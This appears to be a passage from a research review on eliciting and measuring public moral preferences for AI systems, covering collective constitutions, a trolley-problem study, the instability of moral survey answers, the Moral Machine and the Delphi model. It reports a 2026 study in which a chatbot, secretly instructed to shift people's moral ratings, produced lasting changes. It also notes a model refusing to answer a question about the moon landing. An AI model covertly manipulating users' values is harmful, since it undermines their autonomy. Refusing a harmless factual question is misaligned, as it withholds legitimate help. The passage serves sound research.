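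Huang and colleagues then trained two language models that differed only in their constitutions, the lists of principles that guide a model's choice between possible answers during training. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list had more on objectivity, balance and access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and scored about the same as the other model in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, whereas the model trained on Anthropic's list refused to answer. These differences are consistent with the lists, but the researchers had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its principles.

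Two years later OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of writing rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, all of them able to read English and roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about ideal behaviour, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI also had a language model rank the answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with that model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

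Participants never saw the rules, and OpenAI decided what to do about the disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules to allow political content written for a broad audience. It rejected the participants' wish for political content tailored to particular people, citing the risk of large-scale political targeting, and deferred their wish for erotica for consenting adults. The rejection is defensible, because participants judged individual answers, while the danger of targeted persuasion comes from producing millions of them. Still, OpenAI changed its rules where the public's wishes were least troublesome to it. It also concedes that nobody checked the final proposals with the people whose rankings inspired them.

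Anthropic's survey, published in June 2026, had about fifty times as many participants as the 2023 exercise. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in late 2025 and weighted the answers to match the American population. The questions covered hopes and fears about AI and its regulation, but not how a model should act in a particular case. The results showed that 64 per cent worried about losing jobs to AI, and 71 per cent wanted the government to play a part in developing and regulating it. Anthropic reported no change to Claude as a result of the survey.

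Anthropic has written its recent rules with staff and expert reviewers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks external reviewers. There were more than a dozen, including law lecturers, a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, observed that Anthropic does not present the document as a constitution "flowing from the governed". Such reviewers can spot contradictions that a thousand voters would miss, but Anthropic chose them without involving the public.

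### People who cannot answer

All these exercises leave out some of the people the decisions affect. Children would be the easiest to include, because many could answer if asked. Anthropic's 2026 survey included people aged 16 and over, and the 2023 exercise was for adults. On the Moral Machine, children appeared mostly as potential victims, and adults in their twenties and thirties decided how much their lives should count. Those adults were generous to children, but adults may be less generous when children's interests conflict with their own, as in a dispute about noise or screen time.

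A survey fixes the weights at one time, but the machine may use them for many years, on people who were too young to take part or not yet born. Repeating the survey and updating the machine gives those people a say once they are old enough, but this does not help if the decision is irreversible.

Animals are an even harder case. The preference for people over pets was among the strongest on the Moral Machine, and the German commission agreed with it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every visitor and commissioner was human and so belonged to the favoured group. The best available remedy is to appoint someone to argue for the animals, but that person's judgement then becomes part of the system, and nobody can ask the animals whether it is right.

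Researchers can try to fill such gaps cheaply by instructing a language model to answer as a 70-year-old farmer or as a member of a future generation, and can collect a million answers overnight. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to trust these answers, although it comes from models that were not playing particular people. The kidney comparisons by Dickerson and colleagues and the 2026 study of alternatives to dilemmas both found differences between models and people. Even a model that matches the most popular view may miss the minority views that a large survey is meant to find.

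Training a model to behave as the public wishes does not make it a good sample of the public either, and may make it worse at predicting what people think. Huang and colleagues compared their two models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The model trained on the public's principles scored two to three percentage points lower than the other on similarity to every political group. They attribute this to the public's preference for impartiality, which seems to have made the model decline more often to give a political opinion.

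Models can also misread what people have said. OpenAI tried two ways of turning participants' rankings and explanations into changes to its rules, one led by a researcher and one fully automated. The researcher inferred that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

A researcher can check simulated answers for 40-year-olds against the answers of real 40-year-olds and discard the simulation if it fails, but can't do this for dogs or people who will be born in 2100, whose answers can only be simulated. A designer who uses simulated answers for these groups is therefore relying on the model's opinion.

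### Whose conduct people judge

Even if a designer asks the right people, their answers depend on who is supposed to be acting. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults a version of the trolley problem. A mine train has lost its brakes and steering, and its four passengers will die when it hits a wall. Someone at a switch can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Each participant was assigned one of four versions, which differed only in whose action they judged, and said whether diverting the train was morally permissible and whether that agent should do it.

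| Whose action participants judged | Permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| An advanced repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The people in the scenario die in the same way in all four versions. Participants judged the repairman and the plain robot alike on permissibility, and the small gap between them on the other question could easily be chance. Approval fell when the researchers mentioned the engineers. If the last column came from a Bradley-Terry comparison between diverting the train and leaving it alone, diverting would score 3.7 times as high as leaving it alone for the plain robot (0.787/0.213), but only 1.9 times as high for the engineers, although the number of deaths is the same.

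Whether the difference matters depends on how a machine uses the numbers. A majority favoured diverting the train in every version, so a system that follows the majority would divert it each time. A cautious system might require two-thirds support before it takes a life. Based on the permissibility figures, that system would divert the train if its designers had asked about the repairman but let four people die if they had asked about the engineers.

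The statistical evidence is modest. Differences as large as those among the four versions would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 for permissibility and 6 times in 1,000 for whether the agent should divert the train. On the second question, the plain robot differs clearly from the engineers (p = 0.001), but the difference between the repairman and the engineers could be due to chance (p = 0.058). The gaps of eight or nine points in permissibility all have p-values between 0.027 and 0.053, which is weak evidence with six possible pairs to compare. Researchers should repeat the experiment, preferably outside the United States and with more realistic decisions, before a designer relies on the size of the effect.

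Chen and Xie suggest two reasons why mentioning the engineers might lower approval. A repairman makes one terrible choice in an emergency, whereas an engineer has time to think and sets a rule for every similar case. Alternatively, people may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. Participants' written explanations give some support to both reasons. Reasons based on a rule, such as that killing is wrong, were most common among people who judged the engineers (26.7 per cent) and least common among those who judged the plain robot (17.3 per cent). Of those who judged the programmed robot, 12.4 per cent complained that robots should not make such decisions, compared with only 5.6 per cent of those who judged the engineers. If dislike of delegation were the whole explanation, the figure for the engineers should be at least as high, since they delegated the decision by programming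 the robot. The percentages are only suggestive because a language model sorted the explanations into categories.

Chen and Xie cite a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff that found a similar difference in the sharing of scarce resources. People more often wanted fairness put ahead of the greatest total benefit when an AI system was deciding than when a human was. A survey about a doctor allocating kidneys might therefore produce different weights from one about an algorithm allocating them, even with identical patients.

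Designers could aim at the norms for a human in the same situation, the norms for a machine, or the norms for people who build machines. The third seems best for a machine that acts by itself, because its designers decide how to program it and judgements about programming bear directly on that decision. Every robot has makers, and respondents care about that fact, but the version that describes only a robot omits it. Rawls wanted judges who knew the facts of the case, and by his standard people who had not heard about the engineers were less well informed. Chen and Xie give a practical reason as well, warning that a system that follows people's norms for machines may offend the same people once they learn that someone programmed it deliberately.

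A "no" to a question about programming is ambiguous. It may mean that engineers should program the robot to leave the train alone, deliberately letting four people die, or that they should keep robots away from the switch. A better survey would let people choose between programming the robot to divert the train, programming it not to, and leaving the switch to a human. Without the third option, a designer would count every objection to the robot's role as a vote for letting the four die.

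Most existing data do not meet this standard. Visitors to the Moral Machine said what the car should do, without reference to a carmaker, so their answers correspond to those about the plain robot and may overstate how willing people are to have companies program such choices. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 exercise knew that researchers would train a chatbot on their rules, so they were much closer to judging the designers' conduct.

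For a language model that advises someone, the human norms are more suitable. If a nurse asks whether to report a colleague's mistake, the nurse is the one who will act, so the relevant indicator is what people think a nurse in that position may do. The model's own conduct, including whether it should give a verdict, is a separate matter.

Chen and Xie did not specify whether the engineers wrote an explicit rule or trained the robot on data. If the engineers used indicators, they would be programming the robot to do what the public had said it should. Some people might find that more acceptable because no engineer picks the victim, while others might find it worse because no one in particular would be responsible for the death.

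## Whether the weights measure people's moral views

Like any measurement, a moral indicator can be judged on its reliability and its validity. It is reliable if the same people give the same answers when researchers ask again and nothing relevant has changed. It is valid if it reflects what its name refers to, so a valid "weight for age" reflects how much people think a patient's age ought to count. A reliable indicator is not necessarily valid, because a person who uses age only to break ties could answer the same way every week for a year and still be given a misleadingly large weight for age.

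### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, point out that researchers who estimate moral weights almost always question each person only once. The few who have questioned the same people again found that a fair number of answers change within days.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could kill one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories seem less familiar. On average, 49 per cent of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or back. The average reversal covered about half the scale.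 The share of ratings that reversed ranged from 8 per cent for a dilemma about a transplant to 20 per cent for one about gas, and 46 per cent of participants never reversed a rating.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's agreement with general moral statements was about as stable as their verdicts on dilemmas. This suggests that contrived cases like these dilemmas are not unusually likely to produce unstable answers.

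The kidney studies are closer to how researchers estimate weights. In the larger of two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, 52 people answered at least 300 questions each, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. Participants departed from their usual choice at most 1 per cent of the time on three easy pairs, and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three controversial ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and found departure rates of 6 to 20 per cent.

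These figures understate how often two answers conflict. If each answer has a 14 per cent chance of differing from a person's usual choice, two answers picked at random will disagree 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Much of the switching came from close choices. In both kidney studies, researchers estimated each participant's own Bradley-Terry weights and used them to calculate a total for each patient. The closer the two totals, the more often the participant switched. Haste does not seem to be the cause, because the unusual answers took longer. On one of the controversial pairs, they averaged 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the usual ones.

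People's answers are least steady in close decisions. Boerstler and colleagues explain that this is a problem for the method because researchers most need those decisions. Nearly everyone chooses a patient who is better in every respect, so that choice doesn't show how many years of life people think a dependant is worth. Researchers can learn that only from decisions where the two patients are almost evenly matched.

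Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions, which probably made them more stable. A fairer comparison is with a simulated respondent who follows fixed rules without error, whose session models agreed on 88.6 per cent of pairs. By that standard, about nine points of the disagreement come from the person, and the rest comes from fitting a model to only about 60 answers.

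### Noise or a change of mind

Random switching between answers distorts the weights, and a larger sample does not correct this. Suppose 70 per cent of people believe that patient A should get the kidney, and 14 per cent of all answers are reversed by chance. The expected share of answers for A is then 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14 = 64.4 per cent, and the ratio of the patients' scores falls from 2.3 to 1.8. The patients stay in the same order, so a kidney exchange that uses the scores only to break ties would lose little, but a system that trades one consideration against another would be using numbers that are too close together.

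Some switches may be improvements, though. If a participant at first ignored the waiting list and later decided that it matters, a system that treats the later answers as errors will keep applying a view the person has given up. But a system can also mistake tired clicks for a new moral view. Keswani and colleagues ask which answers an AI system should follow, and their data show that this is hard to tell from choices alone.

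The 147 participants whose answers and fitted models were both steady across sessions relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, and their clicks would look the same in either case. If they were tired, a designer should prefer the early sessions, when people still considered everything. If they were working out their views, the last session is the best evidence.

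Another 153 participants were unsteady on both counts and kept changing how much each feature mattered to them. One common type of model was wrong about them 16 percentage points more often than about the steady participants, and its errors usually grew with time since training. Averaging the sessions can misrepresent people's views. If someone treats a criminal record as irrelevant on Monday and decisive on Friday, the average is a moderate weight that they didn't hold on either day.

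Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of their participants a third time to look for signs that reasoning explained the switches. A considered change of mind should last, but people who had reversed a rating between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again in the third. Only 19 per cent of reversals came from people who reported changing their mind after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Most of the switching in that study therefore looks like noise, although people do not always know why they changed an answer.

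Lasting changes are not necessarily reasoned ones either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to raise low ratings and lower high ones. Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 on a nine-point scale to 4.4 straight afterwards and 4.7 two weeks later, while high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. The chatbot argued for whichever side its instructions required, so the fact that a new view lasts is poor evidence that it is better founded than the old one.

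Seeing a percentage alone can also change people's moral judgements. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, showed 2,159 people everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. After giving a verdict, some participants saw what share of the forum agreed with them, without any arguments. In this group, participants switched sides or became less confident in 15.9 per cent of judgements, against 5.3 per cent in a group that saw nothing about other people's views. Whether this counts as noise is debatable, because learning that half of a large group disagrees is some reason to be less sure. But it is a problem for indicators in public use, because once a developer announces that 81 per cent of people prefer one patient, the next survey will partly measure the effect of the announcement.

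### What a fixed weighted sum cannot represent

Even if everyone answered with perfect consistency, the weights could misdescribe how people decide, and the interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* suggest that they often do. In 2024, the researchers asked 20 members of the American public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants named the features that should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and explained their reasons.

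A fixed weighted sum assumes that each unit of a feature, such as an extra year on the waiting list, counts the same, and that it does so whatever else is true of the patient. Ten of the 20 participants departed from the first assumption, for example by applying thresholds. Some gave weight to waiting time only once it reached five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others departed from the second assumption and counted dependants only if the patient or the dependants were young. A designer can fix some of this by adding a feature such as "has waited more than five years", but the thresholds differed from person to person, so a feature that fits one respondent's views will misrepresent another's.

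One participant put years of life first and considered the number of dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependants, B would gain 15 and has one, and C would gain 10 and has two. Under this rule, the participant would choose B over A and C over B, because those gains are close, but A over C, because the gap is ten years. No fixed scores for the patients can reproduce this cycle. The participant might well abandon the rule on seeing the cycle, perhaps in favour of a weighted sum. But a researcher who simply fits a sum to the choices gives them no chance to reconsider.

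When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that adding up weighted features was closest to their own, although they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Four people changed their minds about a feature while explaining it, and six were unsure of some of their judgements.

Twenty interviews cannot show how common each way of reasoning is. A weighted sum may also predict choices well while misdescribing the reasons for them. This matters most for patients unlike those in the survey, because the sum keeps adding the same amount per year where the person would have applied a threshold.

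This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) raise it about tests of language models, and their example also applies to indicators. Knowing that someone cares greatly about harm does not tell us whether they would add up the harm to everyone affected or refuse to use one person as a means of helping others. Similarly, a large weight on the number of deaths cannot show whether a respondent would accept killing one person to save two.

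### A missing third answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group would die. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2020), Bigman and Gray argued that this hid a wish to treat people equally. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, taking one attribute at a time. About half had to choose which group the car should save, and the rest could also answer that it should treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent would save the women, but 97.9 per cent of those with the extra option wanted equal treatment.

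The third answer did not mention killing, which might have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and social status (84.7). The exception was obedience to the law, where 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who were crossing legally. In a third study, of 993 people, 89.9 per cent would rather allow cars on the road that considered only factors such as the number of victims than cars that also considered who the victims were.

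Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white victims. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but this would not mean that the visitors wanted racist cars.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, accept that nobody on their site could ask for equal treatment directly. They point out that visitors could ignore an attribute when choosing, and that if millions had ignored age, its measured effect would have disappeared. They also think the wording mattered more than Bigman and Gray allow. On half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second study than in the first. The second study also recruited a different kind of sample, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

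Their main evidence comes from a page that visitors could open after their 13 dilemmas, with a slider for each of the nine attributes and equal treatment at the midpoint. On the sliders, which 585,531 people used, visitors again strongly preferred saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who were crossing legally. For gender and fitness the most common position was equality, in line with the weak preferences in the main data. The results clearly differed only for social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider. This evidence is weaker because each slider started where the visitor's earlier choices suggested, which may have kept some people near the result the team was checking.

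The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. When people can choose equal treatment, it is the most common answer on gender, fitness and status, so neither data set gives much support for building a preference for women into a car on the basis of the forced choices. The teams do disagree about age. About 80 per cent of people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while slider responses clearly favoured the young. People may not have a single true preference that the right question would reveal. In six studies with 719 participants, reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that the way a question is asked can even reverse which of two acts people judge more moral.

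### Outcomes that are only probable

Every crash on the Moral Machine ended in certain deaths, but a real car would have to weigh probabilities. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 10 per cent chance of killing a child and the other a 50 per cent chance of killing an adult. If the adult's death counts as 1 and the child's as w, a car that minimises expected harm compares 0.10 × w with 0.50 × 1, so it should accept the risk to the child whenever w is below 5. Choosing to spare the child when one of the two is sure to die shows only that w is greater than 1. Someone whose w is 2 and someone whose w is 20 would both spare the child on the Moral Machine, but in this example only the first would accept the risk to the child.

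The size of the majority reflects how widely people agree, so it does not give the value of w. To find w, a researcher has to include the probabilities in the question, for instance by asking how high the risk to the adult would have to be before the respondent accepted a 10 per cent risk to the child. An answer of 30 per cent implies w is 3.

This calculation assumes that people multiply harm by probability, but they may not want to. One certain death and ten people who each face a 10 per cent risk of dying both give one expected death, yet someone could reasonably prefer to spread the risk.

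Each patient in Keswani and colleagues' study had some chance that their immune system would reject the new kidney. The team judged how close each decision was with a simple weighted sum, which gives this chance its own weight, separate from the years of life that a successful transplant would bring. But the number of years a patient can expect to gain depends on the chance of rejection. When that chance rises from 10 to 50 per cent, a patient who would gain 20 years from a successful transplant loses 8 expected years, and one who would gain 4 loses 1.6, yet the sum subtracts the same amount from both.

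### What better measurement would involve

Retests are the most obvious improvement. Boerstler and colleagues think that a single session may be enough where people have a clear preference, but that policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation should not rest on surveys that never check for changes. The checks should also run for longer, because none of these studies followed people for more than a few weeks and a real change of view may take years. Adding each respondent's steadiness to a model achieves little. When Sheraz and colleagues did this with kidney choices, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point and sometimes fell.

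Researchers could also collect a reason with each verdict, at least for the questions they repeat. A participant who writes that they had overlooked the patient's children has corrected a mistake, while one who cannot explain a new answer has probably not reconsidered anything. Researchers would need to check these reports against behaviour, since some of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants said they had changed their minds when their ratings did not show it.

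Respondents also need an "undecided" answer, separate from "treat them equally", because an undecided person may want more information, whereas equal treatment is a definite view. Every option should be equally blunt about who dies. The designers of the survey that Sheraz and colleagues used drew up a "flip a coin" button but left it out of the study.

Each weight should also carry its margin of error through to the decision. If 60 per cent of 289 respondents prefer patient A, sampling error gives a range of roughly 54 to 66 per cent, or a ratio of scores between 1.2 and 1.9. A bigger sample narrows this range but does not reduce other errors. The Moral Machine, with millions of answers, has almost no sampling error, but a change of wording may still move a result by 16 points or more. The statistical model also adds uncertainty. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in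 Models of Moral Judgments*, refitted a model of crash decisions to data from a driving simulator and argued that its results mean little unless they are read together with its assumptions, such as that people's weights follow a bell curve.

A realistic range for the estimate would come from repeating it with different wordings, days and models, and would often include an even split. In one of Boerstler's controversial pairs, 52.9 per cent of the answers favoured one patient. A program with only the ranking would give that patient the kidney every time, but if it also had the range, it could treat the pair as a tie.

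## Predicting moral judgements from free text

The kidney surveys described patients by age, drinking habits and a few other attributes, and only attributes the designers had thought of could receive a weight. People usually describe moral problems as stories, for example about skipping a cousin's wedding, and nobody has a complete list of the features such stories can have. The second way of making an indicator does not need such a list. Researchers collect written descriptions of situations along with people's judgements of them, and train a language model on both. The model then predicts how people would judge a new situation from its description.

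The model estimates p(j | s), the probability that a person from the group that supplied the judgements would give judgement j on situation s. This probability indicates how widely people hold a view, as does the figure of 92 per cent for those who would have the car swerve. The method does not give a number for how much a lie or a broken promise counts in general. A critic of the kidney weights can object to the weight for drinking, but a critic of a text model has to type in sentences and look for a pattern in the answers.

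### What Delphi learned from

Delphi, which went online in October 2021, is the best-known system of this kind. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they assembled from five existing datasets.

| Dataset | Examples in the Norm Bank | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | Rules of thumb about everyday situations, such as that running a blender at 5 a.m. is rude |
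| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Scruples | 28,296 | A choice of the less ethical of two actions |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | Ratings of whether social media posts are offensive |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Labels for clear-cut cases, chosen to avoid divisive ones |

The total of 1.7 million overstates how many judgements people made. Workers wrote about 292,000 rules of thumb for Social Chemistry, and the Delphi team turned these into nearly five times as many examples by rephrasing them as questions, adding background and reversing them. For instance, the team reversed the rule that it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend, so that the model also had to reject the claim that turning them down is wrong. These variations help a model handle different phrasings, but they add no new human judgements.

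Paid online workers made the judgements, and those described in the original datasets were mostly white, educated Americans. The situations also came from a narrow range of sources. One Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole", supplied all or much of the material for three of the five datasets (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*).

Delphi started from T5, a general language model from Google with 11 billion parameters. Other researchers had already trained a version of T5 on common-sense questions. Common sense matters here because judging a dare to touch an electric socket requires knowing what a live wire does. The Delphi team then trained this version on four passes through the Norm Bank, which took about three days. For each description, the model learned to output a label (good, up to the individual, or bad) and a short phrase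 such as "it's rude".

### How often Delphi agreed with people

Jiang and colleagues' headline figure for Delphi is 92.8 per cent agreement with human judges on examples it had not seen in training. They showed each sampled answer to three online workers and counted it as correct if most of them found it plausible. The share was 91.2 per cent for open descriptions and 94.3 per cent for statements to accept or reject, and 92.8 is the average. This is a generous test, because people can find an answer plausible that they would not have given themselves.

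On a stricter test, Delphi's labels for open descriptions matched the workers' labels 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.6 per cent for always guessing the most common label. When the researchers merged "good" with "up to the individual", these rates rose to 93.5 and 66.1 per cent. About two-thirds of Delphi's errors were about whether an act was good or merely allowed, a distinction people may not make very carefully themselves.

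The Norm Bank may have contributed less to this performance than its size suggests. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that a model trained on 0.1 per cent of the examples, about 1,400, reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, and that training on all of them raised this to 93.2 per cent. The underlying language model had probably learned most ordinary moral opinion from general text, and a small number of examples was enough to bring it out.

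### Small changes of wording

The main advantage of free text is that any detail can change the verdict. Delphi returned "it's okay" for throwing a ball, "it's dangerous" for a metal ball and "it's rude" for a meatball. It classified mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as okay for someone living in the middle of nowhere. A weighted sum could distinguish the two mowing cases only if its designers had included a feature for whether the neighbours can hear.

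Jiang and colleagues tested this ability on 259 situations they had written themselves, with different amounts of added context. Delphi got 88.7 per cent right. GPT-3, the strongest general model in their comparison, got 75.4 per cent with three worked examples and 72.6 per cent with thirty.

Irrelevant details could also change Delphi's verdict. It judged practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It judged torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" okay. It judged genocide wrong but accepted it "if it creates jobs", apparently because job creation usually appears in descriptions of good deeds. In an example from Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but not $15 billion.

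The model can score well on average and still fail in these ways, because the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples and few of them mention both genocide and employment. Visitors to the public website, who eventually entered more than four million queries, deliberately tried strange combinations. Within days of the launch, the site carried a disclaimer, and soon users had to tick three boxes before asking a question. A system that makes decisions would also face cases unlike its training data, though usually less strange ones.

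### Prejudice and point of view

To measure prejudice, the Delphi team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all these rights and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but with about 6 per cent of those describing people by wealth or class and none of those describing them by gender or sexual orientation.

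Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the errors from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. The result also shows a weakness in the test. Someone who denies that homeless people have a certain right may be describing how the world treats them, so some of the original errors may not reflect prejudice.

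Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use on people, to look for a broader moral outlook. Its answers put personal autonomy above religious and communal values, and care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. It agreed with every statement that all people's welfare matters equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good. As Fraser and colleagues had expected, the answers were largely close to the views of young, English-speaking North Americans. The adapted questions are a rough measure, but the pattern fits the evidence about the workers in the datasets.

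Delphi was only sometimes accurate about other cultures. It correctly labelled a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean. Its output is therefore best read as a prediction about certain Americans around 2020, even for questions about other countries.

### What the journal version added

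The 2025 paper compares Delphi with newer models and reports two attempts to correct it. One, Delphi+, had already appeared in the revised preprint. The team took 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three workers check each of Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections cut the error rate on the human rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

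The new system, DelphiHybrid, adds written rules. For a query such as "mass genocide for greater good", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the phrase itself, on paraphrases and on parts such as "mass genocide". Rules drawn from ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, including bans on killing and deceiving, produce further verdicts. The system then looks for the set of verdicts with the highest total weight and the fewest contradictions, and outputs the majority verdict in that set. Delphi's own verdict on the phrase was neutral, but the combined verdict was negative.

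The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the website, but 2 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank examples. Its errors are also easier to trace, because a designer can see which verdicts went into the result. Jiang and colleagues present it as a step towards Rawls's later method of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise general principles and particular judgements in light of each other.

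The hybrid's resemblance to Rawls's method is limited. It gives a verdict on the whole phrase a weight of 3 and a rule a weight of 1, numbers the team chose because they worked well on sample cases. For the difficult queries, the answer counted as correct was the one most of five workers had given. So the rules mainly help the system predict opinion more reliably, whereas in Rawls's method a principle can show that a popular opinion is mistaken.

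### One verdict or a distribution

The judgement "It's rude" doesn't show how many people would disagree. Everyday disputes on Reddit show how much disagreement such a statement can leave out. On the forum "Am I the Asshole", a user describes a conflict, and dozens or hundreds of others comment with one of five tags: the poster is at fault, the poster is not, everyone is, no one is, or more information is needed. Other users vote the comments up or down to reach a collective verdict.

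Josh Nguyen and colleagues at the Australian National University sorted 100,000 of these threads into 47 topics, such as weddings, manners and safety, in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022). Most disputes combined two topics, such as friends and manners. Nguyen criticises earlier systems for treating the majority verdict, perhaps with 70 per cent support, as the correct answer, because people with different outlooks reach different conclusions.

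The way a model learns explains how to keep the missing 30 per cent. Suppose that 70 of 100 readers blame the poster and 30 do not. In standard training, the model incurs a penalty of −log of the probability it gave to each answer that a person actually gave. If it gives probability q to blaming the poster, its average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.7. The penalty there is 0.61 (with natural logarithms), compared with 1.39 for a model that is 99 per cent sure. But if a researcher first replaces the hundred answers with the majority label, the average penalty becomes −log q, which is smallest at q = 1. The model then learns to be as certain about this dispute as about one on which all hundred readers agreed.

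A model trained on individual answers can report how opinion is split if its designers let it output probabilities and not only the most likely verdict. The Delphi+ team took a step in this direction by keeping workers' conflicting answers to the same query in the training data. They list as an open question whether machines can learn to give such distributions of opinion.

A distribution over several verdicts also shows how readers disagree, which a single averaged score can hide. On a scale from bad to good, the average is neutral if half of the readers blame the poster and half praise them, but also if everyone thinks that nobody did anything wrong. A machine should probably treat these two cases very differently.

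Checking a predicted distribution of judgements requires many answers per case. The Delphi team called a difficult query "certain" if all five workers gave the same verdict, but when opinion divides 70 to 30, five randomly chosen people will all agree about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵). Busy Reddit threads have enough comments, but the commenters are volunteers who can read one another's verdicts before giving their own. Chen, Shin and colleagues found that just seeing the forum's percentages changed people's judgements.

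### The critique by Talat and colleagues

Talat and colleagues call this kind of system "unsafe at any accuracy". Their argument has three main premises, and Jiang and colleagues have answered some of them better than others.

Talat and colleagues first criticise the lack of context. A phrase such as "stealing money if you are bored" leaves out who is stealing, from whom and with what consequences, and nobody can determine in advance which missing facts would matter. The wording can also be ambiguous. "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" might mean using a cheeseburger as the weapon or stabbing someone who has one, and whether someone "should" do their homework depends on whether "should" refers to their wishes, their goals or the rules. The Norm Bank also includes judgements that are not obviously moral, such as that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy.

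Jiang and colleagues reply only to the last of these points. They include both moral and conventional norms, citing psychologists who find no coherent distinction between the two. The Reddit study gives them some support, since most of the disputes concern manners, family and communication, which many philosophers would classify as convention. This argument doesn't cover the soy milk example, which is a matter of health. The team's formal replies to critics don't address missing context, although they list moving beyond short snippets as an open problem.

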